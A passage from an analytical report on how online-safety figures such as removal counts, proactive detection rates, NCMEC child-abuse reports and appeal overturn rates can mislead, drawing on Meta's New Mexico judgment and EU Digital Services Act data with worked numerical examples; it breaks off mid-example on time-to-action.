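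The remedy does little to improve measurement. Meta must show users under 18 a weekly banner linking to the site that holds its prevalence reports, but the order doesn't change the figures in those reports or require a survey of teenagers. Biedscheid also refused to appoint the independent monitor the state wanted, because the state's proposal was too vague about what to monitor and which standards to apply. He did order Meta to give users a simple way to report unwanted sexual advances. Bejar had urged Meta to let users describe such experiences within the app.

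The ruling also found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico. Zachary Ward, an expert witness and another co-author of the monitoring proposal, analysed a 2023 state survey of students and estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Three experts called by Meta testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive.

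Ward adjusted for other influences that the state survey recorded, but students who were already unhappy may have used social media more, and data from a single year can't rule that out. The estimate also concerns social media use in general, so it can't show whether fewer rule-breaking views or fewer reported bad experiences would have reduced the harm.

Meta said it would appeal the verdict and the judgment. Source NM reported that Torrez expected the process to take "months, if not years", and the five-year period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). In October, Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion in a separate New Mexico case over privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico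 $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

### How far to trust the answers

Mosseri's complaint about surveys has some basis, even with the ruling that prevalence reports give young users too little information. Survey errors can make estimates too high or too low.

Memory is one source of error, because people forget minor incidents and tend to remember older ones as more recent than they were. Instagram's short recall period helps reduce forgetting, and the option "more than 7 days ago" lets people report older events separately.

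Time reported a study by three advocacy groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the past six months. Meta disputed the study as biased. Whatever the study's quality, its six-month figure can't be compared directly with a weekly one. If 13% of teenagers receive an unwanted advance each week, the share over 26 weeks could be 13% if the same teenagers are affected every time, or 97% if each week is independent.

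Small differences in wording can also affect survey figures. Instagram asked users about violent images "that bothered you", but it asked whether they had seen any self-harm or threat of it, regardless of whether it bothered them. The self-harm figure may therefore include people who were glad to have seen a friend's post about recovery.

Non-response could distort the results more than either. Suppose 7% of users received an unwanted advance last week, and 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of every 10,000 people invited, 140 who received an advance and 930 who didn't would answer, so the survey would report 13%, nearly double the true rate. If people who received an advance found the subject too upsetting to discuss, the survey would underestimate the rate. Instagram weighted its data, but weighting by characteristics such as age or country can't correct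 for how reluctant or eager people are to talk about the experience.

The results by age are less reliable because Instagram asked people their age late in the survey, and only 67.5% of respondents got that far. Only people who had reported a problem had to answer a series of extra questions before the age question. If the extra questions made people give up, the published figures for teenagers are too low.

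A survey of current users also misses anyone who left because of a bad experience. A company could therefore lower its survey figure by driving victims away, and a team with a survey target might not realise it had done so. The company could also lower the figure by rewording a question, much as it could lower prevalence by narrowing a rule.

The best evidence that these surveys can detect real change comes from Instagram's BEEF survey, which included a holdout group that had not received changes made by some product teams in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes were significantly less likely to report disturbing violent images or difficulty posting, but more likely to have concerns about privacy. Instagram reported no other significant differences among the problems it compared.

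Lubin and colleagues want courts to require this kind of test, which needs a lot of people. For a problem that affects 8% of users, detecting a fall to 7% takes about 11,000 answers in each group. Each person in Instagram's survey answered questions about only five of the 22 problems, so a similar survey would need nearly 50,000 people per group. A large platform can recruit that many in days, but few outsiders could afford to.

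Whether survey answers predict later harm depends on the kind of harm. A teenager who reports being upset for days by a sexual message is reporting a harm directly, since the distress is itself harmful. But a reported experience is only a possible warning of self-harm or sexual abuse. Surveys may also miss some of the most dangerous contact, because a child who is being groomed may think of the adult as a friend.

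The BEEF survey questioned people only once, so it can't show who came to harm later. A follow-up six months later would help if researchers also knew how people felt at the start, because teenagers who are already depressed may notice and remember more hostility.

Instagram had already taken a step towards comparing its two measures by linking survey answers to its own records, including respondents' recent views of posts it associated with negative social comparison. A company could test prevalence in the same way by counting the rule-breaking posts in each respondent's feed, asking about bad experiences, and surveying the same people again later. If reported experiences predicted later distress much better than views of rule-breaking posts did, the company would have good reason to give its safety teams a survey target alongside their prevalence target.

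## Removal counts, proactive detection rates and reports to police

Surveys and prevalence estimates measure what users see or experience, but most published safety figures count what the company did, such as how many posts it removed, how many of those it found itself and how many cases it reported to the authorities. These activity figures can rise because a service has become safer or more dangerous, or because its software is making more mistakes.

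### Why a removal count can double

Suppose users post V items that break a rule, and the company has a recall of R and a precision of P. It correctly acts on V × R items. Those correct actions are also a share P of all its actions, A, so A × P = V × R, and

A = V × R / P

With 1,000 violations, a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.9, the company takes about 556 actions (500 / 0.9). Three very different changes would each raise that to 1,111.

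| | Actions | Wrongful actions | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 556 | 56 | 500 |
| Violations double to 2,000 | 1,111 | 111 | 1,000 |
| Recall doubles to 1.0 | 1,111 | 111 | 0 |
| Precision halves to 0.45 | 1,111 | 611 | 500 |

Users see more harmful material in the first case and less in the second. In the third, they are no safer, and the company has removed more than 550 additional harmless posts.

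When Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, successful appeals more than doubled. Davy took this as a sign of at least some extra mistakes. That is probably right, but Meta had not necessarily become less accurate. In the table, wrongful actions double at constant precision because the company acts twice as often. If precision had halved from 0.9, wrongful actions would have risen elevenfold, and successful appeals would probably have risen far more than they did.

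The total number of appeals makes this harder to judge. It stayed level, but twice as many removals at the same precision should have produced twice as many appeals if people were as likely to appeal as before. The people affected by the extra removals may have been less inclined to appeal, in which case wrongful removals could have grown faster than successful appeals.

A precision figure for that quarter would have shown how many removals were correct, but correct removals could have doubled because of either more violations or better detection. Prevalence could help distinguish the two. If violations had doubled and recall had not changed, Meta would have missed twice as many posts and prevalence would probably have risen. If recall had doubled instead, prevalence should have fallen.

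A removal count can also fall because a safety measure works and people post less harmful content, which leaves the platform less to remove. Andres and Slivko thought that hateful tweets became rarer in Germany mainly because people wrote fewer of them.

Very large counts are also hard to interpret. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) reported that in 2025 it identified more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts showing potentially suspicious behaviour, and took steps to stop them from interacting with teenagers. Without a precision figure, nobody outside Meta can tell how many of these accounts belonged to dangerous adults. Low precision may be sensible here, because a harmless adult loses little by being unable to contact teenage strangers.

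### What a proactive rate leaves out

Suppose a service has 1,000 violations. Its classifiers find 450 before any user reports them, and it finds another 50 through user reports. Its proactive rate is 90% (450 of the 500 it found), although half of all the violations remain on the service.

If the company then makes its report button harder to find, and reports lead to only ten removals, the rate rises to 98% (450 out of 460) while 40 more violations stay up. Mistaken removals can also raise the rate. If the classifiers removed 500 harmless posts on top of the original 500 correct removals, the rate would be 95%.

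Proactive detection matters most where users are unlikely to report. People who trade child abuse images in a private group do not report one another, so the company has to look for the images itself. But the proactive rate for such a group would be close to 100% whether the company found most of the images or only a handful.

### User reports and the length of the form

The number of user reports depends on how many people see a violation and what share of them report it. The reporting form affects that share. In the EU, users can report a post as illegal or as a breach of the platform's own rules. The DSA requires platforms to make it easy to report illegal content, but EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes how platforms have filled that process with "sludge", meaning needless steps that make people give up. On Meta's services, users first saw a long list of categories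 such as hate speech and bullying, all of which led to a report under Meta's own rules. They had to scroll further down to find the option to report illegal content.

The nonprofit EU DisinfoLab cites research by the digital rights organisation HateAid, which found that such forms seemed designed to make users abandon the report or choose the other route, where platforms have fewer obligations. Neither organisation can know what Meta intended, but careless design would affect the figures in the same way.

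The European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta had broken its duty to provide a simple reporting system. Meta's promises to fix this became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and the company has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). They will pick from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will drop messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first.

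Reports of illegal content will therefore probably rise in 2027, even if the amount of illegal content does not. If 10,000 people a month start a report, and the share who finish rises from 10% with the old form to 40% with the new one, Meta will receive 4,000 reports instead of 1,000. Some of the increase will come from people who would otherwise have reported the same post under Meta's own rules. Meta's proactive rate in the EU may also fall, which would be a sign of improvement, because users will report some posts before its classifiers detect them. Comparing the EU with countries that keep the old form would help show how much of any rise is due to the new form.

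### Reports of child abuse to NCMEC

Companies in the United States must report apparent child sexual exploitation, once they know of it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that makes the reports available to police around the world. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, noted that the law does not require companies to search for abuse or to send timely and substantive information about it. A service that searches could therefore submit a million reports while another with the same amount of abuse lawfully submits none because it does not search.

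NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 21.3 million for 2025. NCMEC cautioned that the 43% fall in 2024 did not mean less harm. Meta had begun to group copies of viral images into a single report, which it says contributed significantly to the drop. Fallon McNulty, an NCMEC executive, also described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports that year. Better grouping and worse detection would both have lowered the total.

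The number of reports does not show how many children or offenders are involved. Just under half of the 29.4 million images in the 2025 reports were unique, as were 28% of the 26.3 million videos. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. This continued circulation harms the person in the pictures, but the number of reports about it is a poor guide to how many children are being abused now.

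Report totals also change when reporting laws change. Online platforms submitted 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Between those years, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which made such reports compulsory. NCMEC believes the new figure is closer to the truth, and it may well be, but the increase in reports doesn't show that trafficking itself increased twelvefold.

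### How many reports police can use

NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports in 2025 as referrals, meaning the reporting company had supplied enough information for police to act, usually including user details, images and a possible location. It classed 4.5 million as informational, because they lacked such details or concerned viral images that companies had already reported many times. The two figures add up to more than the year's total, so they can't be converted into reliable percentages. Classing a report as a referral also doesn't mean that police opened a case.

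Other figures suggest that many reports are of little use:

- More than 10% of company reports did not contain enough information to establish where the offence happened.
- NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, or roughly one in 400.
- Over 80% of the Snapchat reports on which police gave feedback were unusable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports, so the share among all Snapchat reports could be lower.

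Reports of online enticement, in which someone contacts a child to commit a sexual offence, reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than double the year before. Meta submitted nearly 1.2 million reports about enticement and trafficking, but NCMEC found that police could not pursue many of them because of problems with their quality and consistency. More than 800 of the enticement reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. These cases are among the most serious that NCMEC handles, but there are so few of them that doubling their number would barely change the total.

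Reports from Amazon's AI division were an extreme example of low precision. The division submitted about 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning data for training AI models, and the reports contained no information about suspects or locations. When Amazon later had people check them, 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 were confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Those reports made up almost three-quarters of the 1.5 million that NCMEC had linked to generative AI that year.

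### "Junk tips" in New Mexico

Meta sends NCMEC more reports than any other company, nearly 11 million in 2025. It argues that this reflects its investment in detection and doesn't mean the problem is worse on its services. It is right that a high count doesn't mean the problem is worse, but a high count isn't good evidence of effective detection either, because a system that wrongly flags a lot of material would also produce one.

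Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in January 2024 that the company found and reported more than anyone else in the industry. A few months earlier, NCMEC had been warning Meta that police had lost confidence in its reports. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes McNulty's testimony about these warnings. Meta had repeatedly reported the same memes, and its reports about hacked accounts identified only the original owners, which led investigators to dead ends. At the time, about two-thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units, the police teams that handle these cases, were declining Meta's tips. McNulty also said that quality had improved over the past two years or so.

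In its August 2026 judgment, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court adopted the testimony of the state unit's commander, Jonathan Talley, that a majority of Meta's reports were "junk tips". It also found that about 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant, a higher rate than for any other platform. Meta often sent files that none of its staff had viewed, and the unit obtains a warrant before opening such files under a 2016 appeals court ruling.

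The 75% measures extra work and delay rather than false alarms, because a file that needs a warrant may show a child in serious danger. The "junk" description is closer to a measure of precision, but it is based on one commander's experience, and the judgment includes no count or definition.

An agent in the unit testified that tips from Meta doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*. Many tips lacked essential images or text, or did not describe a crime, and officers suspected that Meta was over-reporting to avoid penalties. Meta instead cites the REPORT Act, which widened what it had to report, and its expanded scanning of Instagram, which produced a burst of duplicates in mid-2025 that it says it has fixed.

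Meta also blames NCMEC for part of the burden. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a category for lower-priority sexual conversations, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the units' queues. Meta says a coding error at NCMEC let these conversations through, and that fixing it in early 2026 cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached the units by about 45%. If so, Meta was not to blame for some of the junk reports in late 2025. But the error can't explain NCMEC's earlier complaints, which go back to at least 2023.

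Too many weak reports can leave children less safe, even if the total includes more real cases. Suppose a police unit can check 200 tips a month and receives 200, of which 100 are real. It will reach all 100 real cases. If the company lowers its threshold for reporting and sends 400 tips, of which 120 are real, a unit that checks 200 at random will reach only about 60. NCMEC sorts reports and escalates urgent ones, so the actual loss is probably smaller. But an expert witness told the court that New Mexico's police lacked the resources to investigate all the reports they received, so some real cases may go unexamined.

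### Human review and a detection target

Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new child abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it to NCMEC. Meta must also report its current "rates of detection" of new material as a baseline, report them again at least once a year, and improve the rate by at least 5% by the end of the five-year order.

Human review should raise the precision of the reports police receive and reduce the number of warrants. It will not remove all the junk reports, because the requirement covers only new abuse material. About a quarter of the reports that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent in the last three months of 2025 concerned inappropriate contact with children, and many of those consist of text. Review also takes time, and the judge required Meta to do it "in an expedited manner" but set no deadline.

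A detection target could be much better than a report count, particularly because it concerns new material. Companies can find known images by matching them against a list, but a new image may come from abuse that is still going on. The two requirements also work well together, because if Meta met a detection target by flagging far more doubtful images, its own reviewers would have to deal with the false alarms before they reached the police.

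The order doesn't define the rate of detection. If it means the number of new images found per month, Meta could meet the target because abuse had increased. If it means the proactive rate, Meta could meet it by receiving fewer user reports. Only recall, the share of all new abuse material that Meta detects, would clearly measure what the judge seems to want. Even then, a 5% improvement on a recall of 40% could mean either 42% or 45%. Under the lower reading, Meta would need to improve by only about 1% a year.

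Recall is difficult to measure because nobody knows how much new material Meta misses, and such material is too rare to find by sampling posts. It can instead be estimated from cases that came to light in another way. If police found 200 new images on seized phones that had passed through Instagram, and Meta had already flagged 80 of them, its estimated recall would be 40%. The estimate would be too high if police tend to catch the offenders whose images are easiest to detect. It would also be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 47%. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 42% would take roughly 9,500 such images at the start and another 9,500 at the end, far more than New Mexico alone is likely to provide.

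Meta can't scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. If it calculates its rate only from material it can scan, the rate could improve while more abuse moves into encrypted messages. According to an internal report from 2018, encrypting chats would hide most of the sexualised conversations Meta was detecting unless users reported them. Biedscheid required Instagram to remain without end-to-end encryption but allowed it on Facebook.

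### When activity figures are useful

A company that reports very little abuse may not be looking for it. NCMEC noticed that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, submitted far fewer reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves than members of the public submitted about Roblox. Neither count measures how common this abuse is, but the gap was good evidence that Roblox was missing cases. Roblox has since worked with NCMEC to identify and report more of them.

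Counts can also reveal a sudden loss of detection capacity. In December 2020, an EU privacy rule removed the legal basis for platforms' voluntary scanning for abuse material. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026), until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. It is very unlikely that abuse fell nearly as much. A prevalence estimate would probably have missed the change, because the material is so rare and much of it circulates in private. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so a fall in EU reports this year would again point to weaker detection rather than less abuse.

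Activity figures are also easy to audit. NCMEC has its own copy of every report a company sends, so it can check the company's total without relabelling any posts. It can also count how many reports include a location. The share of reports from the dating app Grindr that did so fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. After the Senate Judiciary Committee published this figure and others like it in April 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies under investigation had significantly improved their reports. By August, Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more.

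More complete reports remove an obvious obstacle to arrests and rescues, but they do not necessarily lead to more of them. The share of reports that police can use is a better target than the total, because sending more unusable reports would lower the share. A company could still raise the share by holding back doubtful cases, some of which would be real, so NCMEC would also need to watch the number of usable reports.

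## Appeal and overturn rates

Any large set of removals includes some mistakes, which users can challenge by appealing. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a company reverses, tends to overstate the error rate for all removals, because users whose posts broke no rule are usually much more likely to appeal than users whose posts broke one.

### What a reversal shows

A reversal usually means that a company removed a post or suspended an account and later restored it. The mistake mainly harms the person who posted. TSPA's *User Appeals* notes that penalties can have significant personal and financial effects, particularly on businesses that can't operate without their accounts. Readers can also miss useful information, as when Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer symptoms.

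Unless people who report posts can appeal, reversals won't reveal harmful material that a company left up. Meta allows these appeals but leaves them out of its enforcement report. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists them separately from appeals by the people whose posts the company acted on. Without that separation, readers can't tell whether a company's reversals mostly corrected too much moderation or too little.

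A company can reduce wrongful removals by removing fewer posts, but this leaves more harmful posts up. Meta's published appeal figures would not show that increase.

### How the rate depends on who appeals

Suppose a company removes 100,000 posts, and 5% of the removals are wrong. If 10% of the 5,000 wronged users appeal, and so do 0.5% of the other 95,000, the company receives 500 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly will reverse 500 of the 975, an overturn rate of 51%. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the overturn rate would be 5%, the same as the error rate.

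In symbols, let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wronged users who appeal, and b the share of other users who appeal. Then

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

or, comparing reversed appeals with rejected ones,

reversed / rejected = e / (1 − e) × a / b

In the example, this is 5/95 × 20, or roughly 1.05, so the company reverses about 105 decisions for every 100 it upholds. The overturn rate depends on the ratio of a to b, so it stays the same if both groups become twice as likely to appeal.

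The table shows that the overturn rate can fall for opposite reasons. In the last row, a simpler form raises the appeal rate to 15% among wronged users and 3% among the others.

| | Wrongful removals | Justified appeals | Unjustified appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| Errors halve | 2,500 | 250 | 488 | 34% |
| Errors double and appealing gets easier | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 36% |

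TSPA says that blatant rule-breakers are unlikely to appeal, but that a single "Appeal" button attracts many more people, even those with little chance of success. Meta's new commitments to the European Commission require it to simplify appeals, according to CEO Magazine Poland's *Meta to Simplify Facebook and Instagram Scam Reports Under EU DSA* (2026). Meta's overturn rate in the EU may therefore change in 2027 even if its accuracy does not.

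If the reviewers are right, the number of successful appeals is the minimum number of mistaken removals. At the table's starting point, 500 reversals mean that at least 0.5% of removals were wrong. The true figure is ten times that, because 90% of wronged users never appealed.

### Reviewer errors and automatic decisions

Appeal reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they reverse 80% of wrongful removals and 10% of correct ones. At the starting point, the overturn rate would be 46%, compared with 51% if reviewers made no errors. If 10% of each group appealed, it would be 13.5% instead of 5%, and 950 of the 1,350 reversals would put rule-breaking posts back online, so an appeals system can expose users to more harmful material.

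Some decisions on appeal involve no reviewer. If the company automatically restored a random 20% of appealed posts to clear a backlog and reviewed the rest as before, the overturn rate would rise from 46% to 57%. Automatic rejections lower the rate, and TSPA says some platforms use them for late appeals. A company could also meet a target for its overturn rate by telling reviewers to reject more appeals.

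Even a correct reversal does not always mean that the original decision was wrong. Platforms often judge appeals under their current rules, so loosening a rule can lead them to reverse many decisions that were right at the time. A website owner may also fix a violation and then win an appeal.

The overturn rate also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic classes some appeals as invalid, for example when someone uses the form to report a new post. If a service approves 40 appeals, rejects 40 and sets aside 20 as invalid, its overturn rate is 40% of all appeals or 50% of those it decided. Meta publishes quarterly figures but may restore a post in the quarter after the appeal, so dividing one quarter's restorations by the same quarter's appeals gives only an approximate rate.

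### Complaints to platforms in the EU

The DSA gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions through a platform's own complaints system. Users have contested about 165 million decisions this way since the law began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

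The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong could be well below the 30% reversed after complaints, because wronged users may be more likely to complain. If they were 20 times as likely to complain as others, and platforms judged every complaint correctly, about 2% of all decisions would have been wrong. If they were five times as likely, about 8% would have been wrong.

The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the reports that very large services filed for those six months. The services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of them, or 39.1%.

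The rise in the reversal rate from 30% to 39% is weak evidence that moderation got worse. Maynard counts partial reversals as reversals, and the Commission does not say whether it does. The Commission's February 2026 statement also may not cover the second half of 2025. If it does cover that period, the reversal rate for earlier complaints was about 27%.

A few services dominate the total. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube decided 83% of the complaints, with very different results.

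| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

Without YouTube, the overall rate would be about 45%. The calculation excludes Google Search because it reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Including those complaints could put the overall rate between 28% and 56%.

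YouTube's low overturn rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok. In the same six months, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, over 90% of all such suspensions that Maynard counted. It may receive an unusual number of hopeless complaints, which would lower the rate. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so a complaints process that is too strict could produce the same figures.

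The high rates for shopping services may partly reflect sellers who corrected a listing and then complained. A wrongly removed listing can cost a seller income, but reversing the removal is weak evidence of how well the service protects buyers from dangerous products.

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the reversal rate depends on who chooses to appeal. Its published precision implies that 8% to 9% of its actions on Facebook and Instagram in mid-2026 were wrong. A 36% reversal rate would be consistent with that if users subject to wrong actions were about six times as likely to complain as users subject to correct ones. The comparison is loose because the precision figures cover a later period than the reversal rate and are not specific to the EU, and because EU complaints can also come from people who reported a post.

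### Rulings by outside bodies

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven certified bodies now offer this free to users, and that the platform bears the costs whoever wins. Few users do this. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

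Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body, decides whether a platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't supply the disputed post within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. Its *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026, covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre made about 10,300 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. It examined the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the rate to 88%.

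A default shows that the platform failed to provide evidence, not that its decision was wrong. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions. When the centre saw the content that led to a suspension on any platform, it usually agreed with the platform.

| Decisions after seeing the content | Number | Overturned |
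|---|---|---|
| Reported posts that the platform left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Reported hate speech that it left up (included above) | 1,433 | 70% |
| Posts that it removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Accounts that it suspended | under 150 | 35% |

The 70% overturn rate for hate speech is more relevant to other users' safety than most, because it concerns posts that people could still see. For example, the centre overturned Meta's decision in each of 20 disputes about racist abuse on Instagram around a Champions League match. Many of the disputed comments compared Black players to monkeys.

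But the 70% covers only disputes that were reviewed, so it doesn't measure how often platforms wrongly reject hate-speech reports. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over posts left up, partly to document patterns of hate speech, and they won 68% of them. Suppose a platform rejects 10,000 reports and is wrong about 500. An organisation that disputes 70 of the wrong decisions and 30 of the right ones will win 70% of its cases, although the platform's error rate is 5%. The disputes are still good evidence that specific violations stayed up, and that some went unnoticed in languages such as Slovak.

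Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate was higher from October 2025 to September 2026, at 74% of the cases in which it saw the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre received 43,000 disputes, initially assessed more than 19,600 as eligible, and saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions.

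Scams became a much larger part of the caseload. The centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up reported scams. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* describes one such case, a Facebook video in which a deepfake of an economist promised a 2,000% return. But scams explain only a small part of the rise, because the rate for all other cases was about 71%. Platforms may have made more mistakes, or users may have brought stronger cases. The two reports also overlap by six months, so they are not separate before-and-after samples.

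The centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, is harder to compare with later figures. Appeals Centre Europe said that more than three-quarters of its 1,500 decisions overturned the platform, but this was a share of all decisions. According to Black Belt News Network, the centre often ruled for users when platforms sent it no details. Comparing the three-quarters figure with the later 59% and 74% would suggest a fall and recovery that may not have occurred.

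YouTube sent the centre no content in the first period, saying the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since agreed on data sharing, but Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the year to September 2026.

Default decisions also affect other bodies' figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, the Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, ruled against platforms in 84.4% of concluded cases but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that it expected the platform to supply, User Rights decided 66% of cases without the full information.

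Maynard found that outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of 7,770 decisions in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach these bodies or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves. Defaults probably also explain much of the rate. The Commission reports a much lower rate for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, at 52% of closed cases.

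### Whether rulings reduce harm

Rulings against platforms are not binding, and they can protect other users only if the platforms act on them. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes from the three civil society organisations but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. At User Rights, close to 90% of TikTok cases ended in line with its recommendations, compared with about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Platforms may therefore remove very few harmful posts even when the overturn rate is high.

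Outside review could still help indirectly by giving platforms a reason to make their initial decisions more carefully. Fiala and Husovec tested this in 2018 and 2019 with a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. According to Sullivan and colleagues, platforms' decisions in the game became more accurate when users could take disputes to an outside body.

That result is hard to apply to the EU system. In the experiment, rulings were binding, and users paid a significant fee that they got back only if they won, which discouraged weak cases. EU rulings are not binding, and competition between dispute bodies has driven user fees to zero. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality, though they work with platforms through an industry partnership, and platforms have a financial interest in fewer disputes.

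The experiment also measured accuracy rather than harm. The EU figures count decisions, not injury, financial loss or distress, so we can't tell from them whether people are safer on services with lower overturn rates. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen users a better appeals process and comparing their later losses and distress with those of other users.

### The 2019 expert group

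Facebook received advice about this problem in 2019 from its Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics it had asked to assess its safety figures. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote their report, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019).

The group recommended that Facebook publish accuracy rates and, separately, rates of appeal and reversal, so that nobody would have to rely on reversals alone to measure accuracy. In *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), Facebook agreed to publish how much content people appealed and how much it restored. Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, announced that both figures would appear in Facebook's next enforcement report. Facebook responded differently to the request for accuracy rates.

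Facebook replied that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break its rules, and that it was looking for a measure of accuracy that could handle such posts. The difficulty is real, but it affects appeals too, because a second reviewer may take a different view of a borderline post. Facebook ended up publishing appeal figures for years before it published precision. Meta now warns that the number of appeals is not an indicator of accuracy.

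The group also suggested looking for ways to relate prevalence to real-world harm. Facebook said its enforcement report could not meaningfully establish such a relationship and left the question to wider research.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

A company can recheck a random sample of its decisions to estimate an error rate that doesn't depend on who appeals or how the appeal form is designed. Suppose it randomly selects 2,000 removals and asks specialists to judge each post without knowing what the first reviewer decided. If they find 100 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 6%.

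The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, proposed something similar after the breast cancer case. It asked Meta to continuously check a representative sample of automated removals and reverse any mistakes. Meta said it had done this or already did it, but according to the board, it published nothing to show this. In another case, the board said that counts of restored posts lack the detail of an internal audit. Facebook acknowledged that it had separate error rates for human moderators and automation but refused to give them to the board.

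Meta's precision figures now come from relabelling a sample of the items it acted on. Relabelling a second sample, of posts that people reported and Meta left up, would show how often it wrongly rejects reports and help interpret the 70% reversal rate for hate speech. Neither sample would include violations that nobody reported and Meta never found. Measuring those requires prevalence or recall estimates.

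Specialists will sometimes disagree, so a company should publish how often they do. It should report serious mistakes separately, because wrongly suspending a business account for a month does more damage than hiding a joke for an hour. It could also ask the people affected by the mistakes in the sample, including those who never appealed, what they lost.

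## Time-to-action

A company can correctly decide that a post breaks its rules, but only after nearly all of the post's eventual viewers have seen it. Time-to-action figures should include this delay, but many start from a user's report, which may come long after the post began to spread.

### When the clock starts

In the earlier example, a user posted a video at 9 a.m., a viewer reported it at 2 p.m., and the company removed it at 4 p.m. Suppose also that a classifier flagged it at noon and the viewer received a reply at 5 p.m.

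The company then changes its system so that the classifier flags videos only after there is more evidence, such as angry comments, and software answers reports automatically. The first change shortens the review queue. A similar video is also posted at 9 a.m., but the classifier doesn't flag it until 6 p.m. A viewer reports it at 7 p.m. and gets a reply within a minute, and staff remove it at 8 p.m.

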